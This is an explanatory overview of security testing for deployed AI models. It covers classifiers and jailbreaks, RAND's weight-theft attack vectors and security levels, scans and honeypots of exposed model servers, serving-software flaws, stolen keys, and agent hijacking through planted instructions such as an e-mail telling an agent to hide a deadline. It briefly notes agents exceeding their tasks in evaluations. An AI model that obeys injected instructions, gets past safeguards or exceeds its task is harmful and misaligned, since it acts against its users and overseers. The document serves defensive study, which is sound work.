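# Security evaluations of deployed AI models: remote access, misuse and the theft of weights

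## What a deployed model exposes and who might attack it

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, usually over the internet. The developer runs the model on owned or rented computers and sells or gives away access. Customers type into a chat page, or their programs send requests through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.

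A security evaluation is an attempt to find out what a hostile party could do to a deployed model, or with it, before a hostile party does. Testers attack the system with the owner's permission, or inspect its defences, and report the weaknesses they find. Banks and cloud companies have paid for this kind of work for decades. Language models add two complications. A customer with a valid login can do serious damage just by getting a harmful answer from the model. The model's weights, which are the developer's most valuable file, also have to be stored in readable form on the machines that answer strangers' questions.

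### The path of a request

Suppose a customer's program sends a question to a hosted model. The parts of the system are much the same everywhere, though some of the steps below may share a machine or run in a different order.

Users send requests through an account. A thief who has the account's password or key can use the model at the owner's expense and in the owner's name, and can read past conversations if the service stores them. Bans and usage limits apply to accounts, so an attacker who has many can keep working after losing one. Some accounts are more useful to an attacker than others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives some users access to models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and a stolen login of that kind would spare a misuser the work of getting around the classifiers.

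Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design the company was still researching. In it, the next machine, the API server, decrypts the customer's prompt, turns it into tokens (the word fragments a language model works on) and runs most of the logic behind the request. Because the server handles text unencrypted, an intruder could read or alter what customers send and receive, which may include unreleased code or business plans. The intruder could not steal the weights from it, because the server never receives them.

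An input classifier then screens the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives two common signals for this: perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, and the verdict of a separate guard model trained to spot harmful requests. If a prompt passes this screen, the model may still refuse it. The paper lists five other kinds of defence besides input screening. A developer can train the model to refuse, rewrite the prompt to neutralise it, intervene while the model computes, revise the answer, or screen the answer before it goes out. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards, and it succeeds only if it beats every one that the developer has switched on.

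The prompt now reaches the inference server, the computer that holds the weights and produces the answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains why this is the most exposed point. Running a model means repeatedly multiplying inputs by weights, and the hardware needs the unencrypted values because techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at this scale. An attacker who controls the server can therefore take unencrypted prompts, answers and weights.

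Parties other than the developer's staff also have access to that machine. *Security Model*, a documentation page from the AI developer Cohere, lists those in the path of a typical hosted request: the infrastructure provider, the software layer that loads and serves the model, the model provider, and the operator of the service. In a conventional set-up, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host computer's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed area of the hardware that even the operating system cannot read, and a key server releases the decryption key only after that area has proved cryptographically which code it is running. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the key server belongs to the model owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login could change the rules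 on who may decrypt. An attacker can also use the prompt itself, if its text causes the software around the model to run the attacker's commands.

An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is written. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an older design that paired an input classifier with an output classifier that did not see the prompt. Coded language, metaphors and substituted words can get past such an output classifier, so the newer design judges the output together with the prompt. An attacker who gets past this last check receives the harmful text. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks. These cannot retract an answer, but they can identify the account that requested it.

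A model's answers depend on its weights, so even a harmless answer reveals some information about the model. Without breaking into any systems, an attacker who collects enough answers may be able to calculate some of the weights (parameter extraction) or train another model to imitate the first (distillation).

Many deployed models also work as agents, which read web pages and e-mail and carry out tasks with the user's permissions. Some of the text they read was written by neither the user nor the developer, and an attacker can hide instructions in it to take over the agent. This attack, called agent hijacking, lets the attacker do whatever the user had allowed the agent to do.

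### Three questions, and why theft is different

Nearly every test addresses one of three questions about what an attacker could gain along this path. Can an outsider get into an account, a server or an agent? Can a user cause harm with the access the developer gave them? Can someone copy the model, either by taking the files or by learning from its answers? A single weakness can bear on more than one question. For example, an intruder on the inference server may also be able to copy the weights, which could take minutes or months depending on how fast they can transfer data out.

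Misuse and theft can lead to the same harm, since someone may steal the weights in order to misuse the model, but the developer keeps much more control when the model is hosted. Every request from a customer passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, tighten a classifier, ban the account or withdraw the model. A stolen copy runs on the thief's computers, where the developer can do none of these things. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that running models with published weights locally similarly limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. A stolen model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but they offer little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

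A stolen model is also cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US non-profit research organisation RAND, compares the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights and computing power, a thief would need only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the structure of the weights may reveal. Nobody can undo a leak, and the report counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked by 2024, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

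### RAND's framework for the theft of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, introduced terms that are now commonly used to discuss the theft of weights. It lists ways to steal weights and provides a scale of attackers and a matching scale of defences. The list covers 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes that bring a thief closer to the weights, grouped into nine categories.

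| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Known flaws the target has not patched; known flaws with no complete patch; individual zero-days; a standing supply of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws in encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in its code; secret material that undermines a protocol |
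| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Misconfiguration; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways of logging in |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain; prompts that trigger code execution; model extraction; model distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks cut off from the internet; side channels such as leaked electronic emissions; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
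| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading physical access controls; defeating hardware security; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code and infrastructure; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation itself approved |

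A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor has not yet found or fixed, so the victim has no patch to install. Security staff at any large company would recognize most of the list, and only five entries are specific to AI. The list's breadth matters because the routes are independent, and even excellent software security does not protect against a bribed employee or a forgotten backup.

The attackers fall into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes the abilities of those below it and has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both sets of definitions unchanged and extends the framework from weights to the know-how behind them. It lists 44 attack vectors for that know-how.

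| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical cases | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own tools | Individual professional hackers | SL2 likely thwarts most opportunistic professional efforts |
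| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely thwarts crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 likely thwarts most standard operations of this kind |
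| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

*Securing AI Model Weights* scores how likely one operation is to succeed for each attack vector and class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day scores 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3, and 5 for both OC4 and OC5. An amateur with $1,000 therefore has at most a 20 percent chance, while a state service has more than 80 percent. The largest increase is between the lone professional (OC2) and the ten-person team with months to spend (OC3). The scores for extracting a model through its answers rise much less, from 1 for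 the three lower classes to 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5.

Amateurs score 3 on three vectors (unpatched software, social engineering and exposed credentials) and lower on the rest. OC5 scores 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors. Nine vectors, including side channels and placing a spy in a job, score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state classes. The report's main text counts eight of these, and its summary gives about a dozen that are out of reach for nonstate actors. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably ignore all nine, but this would leave it open to attacks by states.

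These scores assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, so a developer with better defences should fare better. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief nearer to the weights, though it may be only one of many steps needed to steal them. But each score describes a single operation, and attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 65 percent. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 such operations a year, according to the definition of OC4.

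### How RAND arrived at the numbers

The scores are expert judgements. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, along with national security officials, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team listed an attack vector if they found evidence that it had been used in a real attack on a digital system, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported unpublicised real cases. Experts then estimated feasibility, reviewed the draft scores, raised objections and discussed them in workshops.

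Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The authors describe the published score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. They overrode an expert only where known cases contradicted a claim that an attack was infeasible. Agreement was good on ordinary computer intrusion and on the weaker attackers, but poor on side channels, stockpiles of zero-days and what states can do generally. On the five AI-specific vectors, the experts agreed mainly that nobody knew. Those five entries are also the most likely to have become outdated since 2024, because the authors marked all of them as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly.

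The estimates may be too low for states, because an estimate based on detected attacks leaves out the most successful operations. Most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

This uncertainty carries over to the security levels. RAND (2024) first assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 on the vector it guards against, then adjusted the set of measures at each level in further rounds with experts. The benchmark for SL1 is the security a company gets from using modern cloud platforms properly. SL2 applies industry best practice everywhere and keeps weights off laptops. SL3 restricts who and what can access the weights, adds an insider threat programme, and requires two independent layers of security.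 SL4 requires four layers, isolated storage and hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for production use, a network with no connection to the outside world.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but that conclusion is starting to become outdated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to put SL5 within reach of AI companies by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on things like buildings and chips that take years to arrange. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design as buildable with proven technology, but its limited connectivity and fixed software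 confine it to uses such as national security and emergency response. Neither gives a company a way to serve millions of internet customers at SL5. Determining where developers stand on the scale today requires an audit.

Nevo and colleagues' framework covers only theft. It leaves out misuse through legitimate APIs, as well as hidden instructions that hijack a model without running code. A developer could therefore reach SL4 and still sell a model that any customer can jailbreak.

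### Kinds of test

Security tests differ in how much access the developer gives the tester. A black-box tester has the same access as any outsider, which for a hosted model means an ordinary account and the public documentation. A white-box tester receives internals such as source code, system designs and sometimes the weights. Grey-box testing covers everything in between, such as a staff login without source code, or an account with one classifier switched off.

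RAND advises defenders from SL3 upwards to assume that attackers have unexpected access, because they are insiders, hold zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers. Under that assumption, white-box tests are more realistic than black-box tests. A black-box tester starts without inside knowledge, as an outside attacker would, but a patient attacker learns about the system over time, while a tester hired for two weeks may spend most of that time learning what an employee could explain in an hour.

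Tests also differ in form. Red teaming, in the broad sense, is any attack made with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team might try to reach the weights by whatever route looks promising, including through staff or buildings. A penetration test is narrower, with a fixed list of systems to break into and a fixed period in which to do it. In a bug bounty, the company invites anyone to look for flaws and pays for each valid one they report. This brings in many kinds of skill but gives the company no say over what anyone examines. An audit compares the company's controls with a written standard, without attacking anything. It can therefore cover things that no attack would test, such as how quickly staff lose access when they resign, but a control that satisfies the auditor can still fail to stop an intruder.

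RAND's benchmarks call for more testing at each security level (SL). Bug bounties and outside reviews begin at SL2. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing and an elite external red team that has access to design and code and must also act as an insider. At SL4, testers make repeated manual and automated attempts to steal the weights. SL5 adds a continuous search for undiscovered flaws.

Whatever its form, a test that breaks in proves more than a test that does not. One success shows that a hole exists, and no later failure can cancel it. (If the tester had inside knowledge, it remains open whether an outsider would have found the same hole.) A failure has two possible explanations: there was no hole, or this tester did not find it in the time allowed. How far it should reassure anyone depends on how good the tester was. Suppose that before the test the chance that an exploitable hole exists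 is *p*, and that the tester would find an existing hole with probability *d*. After a failed test, the chance that a hole exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If a model has an 80 percent chance of containing a security hole, and a short black-box test would find that hole three times in ten, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 74 percent. If a long white-box test would find the hole nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to 29 percent. These inputs are invented, and in real tests hardly anyone knows the detection rate, so a report of "no critical findings" means little unless it also gives the testers' access, time and skill.

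When testers fail to break a system's defenses, the result is evidence mainly about attackers in their own class. Ten good professionals working for several months are an OC3 operation, so their failure is decent evidence about similar attackers. It is very weak evidence about an OC5 operation, which has a hundred times as many people, a thousand times the budget and techniques the testers have never seen.

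## Testing whether outsiders can reach model servers and accounts

An outsider who gets into an AI system may gain any of three kinds of access, which news reports often fail to distinguish. The intruder may be able to send prompts to the model at the owner's expense, run their own code on the server and so control the machine and its data, or read and copy the weights. A stolen API key normally allows only the use of the model. Someone who can run code on an inference server can usually read the weights too, but still has to copy them off the server.

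Testers have four main ways to check whether outsiders can reach model servers and accounts. They scan the internet for servers that respond to requests from outsiders, set up decoys and record who attacks them, review the code of serving software (the programs that load a model and answer requests), or attack a system with its owner's permission. These methods reveal little about stolen keys and contractors' logins. Most public evidence about those comes from victims and journalists.

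### Scanning the internet for open servers

In an internet-wide scan, testers send a harmless request to each address on a list, which can in principle include every public address. They count a reply as a finding if it is typical of the program they are looking for. One program they look for is Ollama, free software for running downloadable models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing a single setting opens it to everyone. For *Silent Brothers*, the research unit of the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which maps the internet. They scanned for 293 days and found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

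Far fewer hosts than that were open on any given day. The scan found 36 percent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for 76 percent of the 7.23 million observations. Home internet connections often change address, so some of the hosts that appeared once may be computers also counted under another address. Cyera, another security company, estimated in May 2026 that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed at that time, according to NewMaxx (2026). That estimate is hard to reconcile with SentinelOne's smaller total over ten months, unless exposure grew quickly or the two companies counted differently.

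A stranger who finds one of these hosts can use its model for free. The weights are rarely worth stealing, because anyone can download the three most common model families (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2). Most of the models are small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters the most common size range, but they can still write spam and phishing messages in bulk, and no provider is watching for abuse. SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts whose standard instructions tell the model to ignore its safety training.

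The company is most worried about the 48 percent of hosts that advertise tool calling, the ability to request actions from other software. If an owner has connected such a model to private files, a stranger could ask it for their contents. But the scan read only what each host advertised, and a model can support tools without its owner having connected any, so at most 48 percent of hosts could expose private files through tool calling.

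Scans miss servers behind a login or a firewall, and it is not always possible to identify the owners of the servers they find. SentinelOne could not classify the network type of 19 percent of hosts, which makes it hard to warn their owners. A count of open Ollama machines is also almost no help in assessing the large developers' hosted models.

### Recording attacks on decoys

Scans find open servers but do not show whether anyone abuses them. To find out, researchers set up a decoy, or honeypot, which imitates a badly configured model server and records every request. Ordinary users have no reason to contact it, so nearly all the traffic comes from people or programs looking for open servers, including other researchers running scans.

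*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Lenhard's fraud-detection company, Vectoral, launched in late October. They imitated Ollama, vLLM (a serving program) or LiteLLM (a gateway that forwards requests to models from several providers). The first malicious request arrived within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but roughly three quarters of the requests were only for information, such as which models were available. About 6 percent of the addresses, some 680, ever sent a request to generate anything. The total number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much theft the decoys attracted.

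The totals from different companies are not comparable either. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its network of decoys, but an "attempt" is a narrower category than a request. A more useful result is that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its public disclosure, so an owner who installs updates once a month would have been too late.

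When the security company Sekoia set up a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, one attacker stole the credentials stored on it and then tried to misuse its AI agent. Such credentials could matter more than the server itself, since they may include keys to paid models and other services.

Decoys mainly attract attackers who search the whole internet. A group that wants a particular company's model has no reason to touch them, and a careful attacker may recognise a decoy and leave. A decoy that runs nothing cannot show whether the attack would have worked, which limits what is known about one of the most widely reported cases of 2026.

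### The agent that runs on other people's models

In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack agent sent its full working instructions to a decoy run by the security company Symantec, apparently mistaking it for a real model that would direct the attack. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) gives the details, which Symantec released in October. The operators told the model to look for new targets, break into common web frameworks, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps and was not to ask a human for approval. The request also defined about 74 tools for the model to use.

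The agent only needs to use a model, so its operators do not have to break into the machine that hosts it. The owner of the model or account pays for the planning while the agent attacks other people's computers. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, any ban falls on the account's owner. The operators had prepared for commercial models by including a jailbreak in the prompt that presented stealing passwords and keys as routine development work.

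Symantec's evidence shows that someone wrote these instructions and sent them to what looked like an open model. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a text that turned out to be a script for installing mining software. The decoy recorded both requests and ran neither, so the capture does not show that the agent ever broke into anything. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes the agent only as "designed to" carry out a full attack without human intervention. This may not be an isolated case, since Zenity also reports that attackers have used exposed AI servers to run autonomous agents against live targets belonging to third parties.

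### Reviewing the code of serving software

A properly configured server can still have flaws in its software. In a code review, testers read the source code and try out suspected flaws on their own copy of the program. In Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), automated tools flagged suspicious passages in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source program for serving models, but testers had to analyze the code manually to show that an attacker could exploit them. A flaw with a demonstrated consequence is called a finding, and it usually receives a public identifier and a severity score out of 10.

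The reviewer found two flaws that an outsider could use to crash Triton remotely, each with a severity score of 9.8. Citing related work by the cloud security company Wiz, Trail of Bits also thought an attacker could realistically use them to run code.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that could give an outsider without a login full control of a Triton server. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory. A feature meant for customers accepted that name without checking whether the memory belonged to the person asking, so an attacker could read and change its contents. Wiz saw several ways to run code from there but withheld the details. Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA released a patch on August 4.

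Wiz describes a way to run code and lists model theft among the possible consequences. Press coverage such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* repeated the list. The inference is reasonable, but Wiz does not report that anyone stole a model this way.

The same team found two flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that weaken the separation between cloud customers. Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, each inside a container, a software partition that should keep it from seeing the others. The toolkit gives containers access to the graphics chips that run AI models. Wiz calls the flaws container escapes because they could let code break out of its container into the host machine. An attacker would not need to get past a login, because a paying customer can already run code in a container. Code that escapes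 may be able to access other customers' files on the machine, including any model weights. NVIDIA has patched both flaws.

Another flaw spread because programmers copied each other's code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes research that began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models. Llama Stack accepted network messages without checking who sent them, and unpacked them with a Python routine that runs any code hidden inside. Oligo then found nearly the same lines in four other serving programs. In one of them, SGLang, the vulnerable file began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Anyone who could reach the message channel could run code on the server, and Oligo recorded working attacks on NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server.

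An outsider can attack a real company this way only if they can reach that channel, and a code review cannot determine whether they can. Oligo ran a scan and found thousands of open channels that use the same messaging library, "some clearly belonging to production inference servers". But many kinds of software use the library, so we can't tell from this count how many vulnerable AI servers were open. Oligo also lists well-known companies that have adopted SGLang, including xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, which shows that the program is popular but not that any of these companies had left the channel open.

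NewMaxx explains that a flaw in Ollama, which Cyera named "Bleeding Llama", let anyone who could reach a server read parts of its working memory, which could include API keys and other users' conversations. The flaw alone did not let an attacker run code, but a leaked key might let them use a paid model elsewhere. Ollama's developers released a fix on February 25, 2026, without marking it as a security update in the release notes. Until Cyera disclosed the flaw on May 5, nearly ten weeks later, many owners had no particular reason to install the new version.

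| Software | What the flaw allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Triton (found by Wiz) | Control of the server without a login | NVIDIA patched it in August 2025 |
| NVIDIA Triton (found by Trail of Bits) | Crashing the service; running code is plausible | Affects versions up to 25.06; Wiz advised moving to 25.07 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Breaking out of a container to the host machine | NVIDIA patched both flaws |
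| Meta Llama Stack | Running code | Meta patched it in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Running code | The project replaced the vulnerable engine as the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Running code | NVIDIA added a check on messages in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Running code | Modular patched it in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Running code | Fixes still incomplete in late 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (research software) | Running code | Still vulnerable in late 2025 |
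| Ollama ("Bleeding Llama") | Reading server memory, including keys and conversations | Ollama's developers fixed it in February 2026 |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the problems they describe. Oligo Security, for example, ends its report by describing how its own product detects the flaw. This is a reason for caution about estimates of how many servers are at risk and what an attacker might do next. There is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, because Meta, NVIDIA and others changed their software in response.

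Code review also cannot show whether a particular company has installed patches or uses strong passwords. Outside reviewers mostly study open-source programs, so they learn little about the private software that the largest developers write for themselves.

### Authorised attacks

Penetration tests check whether outsiders can reach model servers and accounts by attacking a company's system as it actually runs. The testers work from an agreed list of systems for an agreed period, and they report each way in that they actually followed, with a record of every step. Good testers can combine a forgotten password, an unpatched program and a badly configured firewall into one successful attack, whereas a scan or a code review would have found only one of the three. A test misses anything outside the agreed list, and its results describe the system only as it was during the test.

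Companies usually keep the reports confidential because they would show attackers ways into the network. The nearest public equivalent is Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into products on a published list. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one result from the contest, a flaw that an outsider without a login could combine with others to run code on a Triton server with full administrator rights. NVIDIA has released an update. The contest shows that skilled people can break the product, but they attack a machine set up for the contest, without the firewalls and monitoring that a careful company would add. So although there is good public evidence about serving software, there is very little about whether an outsider could get into a particular developer's inference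 servers.

### Stolen keys

Many attackers get in with someone else's API key, so they don't need to exploit a flaw. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking. The term also covers the use of open servers like those in the Ollama scan, but stolen keys and cloud passwords are worth more because they give access to the strongest commercial models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, and underground markets that trade credentials for language models. A bill can reach $100,000 within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Some thieves set up proxy services that pass other people's requests through the stolen account. Lenhard had earlier described a market that resells access to American models at a steep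 discount, using stolen keys and using accounts that sellers register in bulk.

A thief who steals an API key can use a model within the limits of that account. A stolen cloud password can be worse, since it may let the thief rent machines and run their own programs at the victim's expense. Neither would normally expose the weights of a model hosted by its developer. But if a company keeps its own model in the same cloud account, the password might give the thief access to the folder where the weights are stored.

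The size of these bills is a poor guide to the typical case. Investigators tend to hear from a victim after an alarming invoice, so a thief who uses a modest amount each month may go unnoticed for a long time. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, and attempts with stolen API keys were among the most common kinds. This confirms that thieves try out stolen keys in large numbers, but it doesn't show how many of the keys work.

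### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can also gain access through contractors' accounts. The best-known case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and offered only to a group of about 40 companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named. The Next Web noted that the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

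*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practice, which it knew about partly from data that hackers took from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared.

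Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". On April 22 it told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). Neither statement confirmed who got in, how, or for how long. However, the live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model.

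Several accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline says the group "leaked" the model, which could suggest that the weights got out, but the reports describe people sending prompts to a model that stayed on its servers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on security at AI companies, calls the case a reported breach of Anthropic's systems, although Anthropic said the activity occurred at a vendor. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. The only evidence he offered was how easily the group had succeeded.

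Lindner also argued, more convincingly, that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. The usual tests probably would not have caught the problem in advance. The group had a contractor's access, so a scan for servers open to strangers could have found nothing, and a review of the serving software would not have covered who held accounts. A penetration test would have found the route only if the agreed list of systems to test included the vendor's environment. A more direct check would be to give a tester an ordinary contractor's login and see which unreleased models they can reach.

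## Testing whether an attacker can take over a deployed agent

An attacker needs no login to reach some AI agents. An agent that sorts a user's e-mail has to read whatever strangers send, and an agent that compares hotel prices has to read pages that anyone could have written. Agent hijacking exploits this. (Agents have also exceeded their tasks during evaluations with no attacker involved, which is a different failure from hijacking.)

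### Instructions and data in one text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, divides that input into the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages, files and tool output. The model should follow the developer and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. Nothing in the input format enforces this. Training makes a model more likely to ignore instructions in the data, but the model still has to judge from wording and context which sentences are instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

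The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has studied agent hijacking since early 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old weakness in computer systems, the failure to clearly separate trusted commands from untrusted data. Database programmers can defend well against their version of it by sending commands and data separately, but agents built on current language models generally have to combine the two.

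Filtering out suspicious text offers limited protection against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an e-mail that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's e-mails. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, and often has to be done without the necessary context.

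### What a hijacking test consists of

Testers give the agent a legitimate task and plant an instruction with a harmful goal in the material it will read. An automatic check, usually a program, then determines whether the agent achieved that goal. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. A fake marketing message in the inbox contains an instruction to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program can look for that exact action in the record of what the agent did. In most of the study's scenarios, a second judge scores the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it conceals the attack from the user.

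CAISI's first experiments, published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to attack at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

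The 11 percent therefore measured how well the model resisted old attacks, and gave little evidence of how well it would resist someone who studied it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but fixed sets of attacks still have this problem, and *AutoPI* reports that researchers still measure most published success rates against them.

CAISI also tested the agent on injection tasks more dangerous than those in AgentDojo: running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and writing personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI often got the agent to carry out each of them. An average success rate over such tasks can mislead, because a harmless e-mail to a stranger counts as much as a theft of files followed by a ransom demand. Among the tasks CAISI compared, it was particularly worried about running a malicious script,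 since that attack often succeeded and could enable many others.

### What repetition does to a success rate

A model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions, so an attacker who fails once may simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

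1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^25). With a 1 percent chance per attempt, the figure is 22 percent.

CAISI tried each of five injection tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. The formula would have given almost 100 percent, but it fails here because 57 percent was an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Repeating an attack that often works makes success nearly certain, but repetition helps little if the agent almost always resists. For example, if an attack works 10 percent of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 5 percent. From that average, the formula gives 72 percent after 25 attempts, but the attacker would succeed in only 46 percent of scenarios.

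Results for a later model show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. The formula, applied to the one-attempt rate, predicts 38 percent for ten attempts, which is close, and 99 percent for a hundred, which is far too high.

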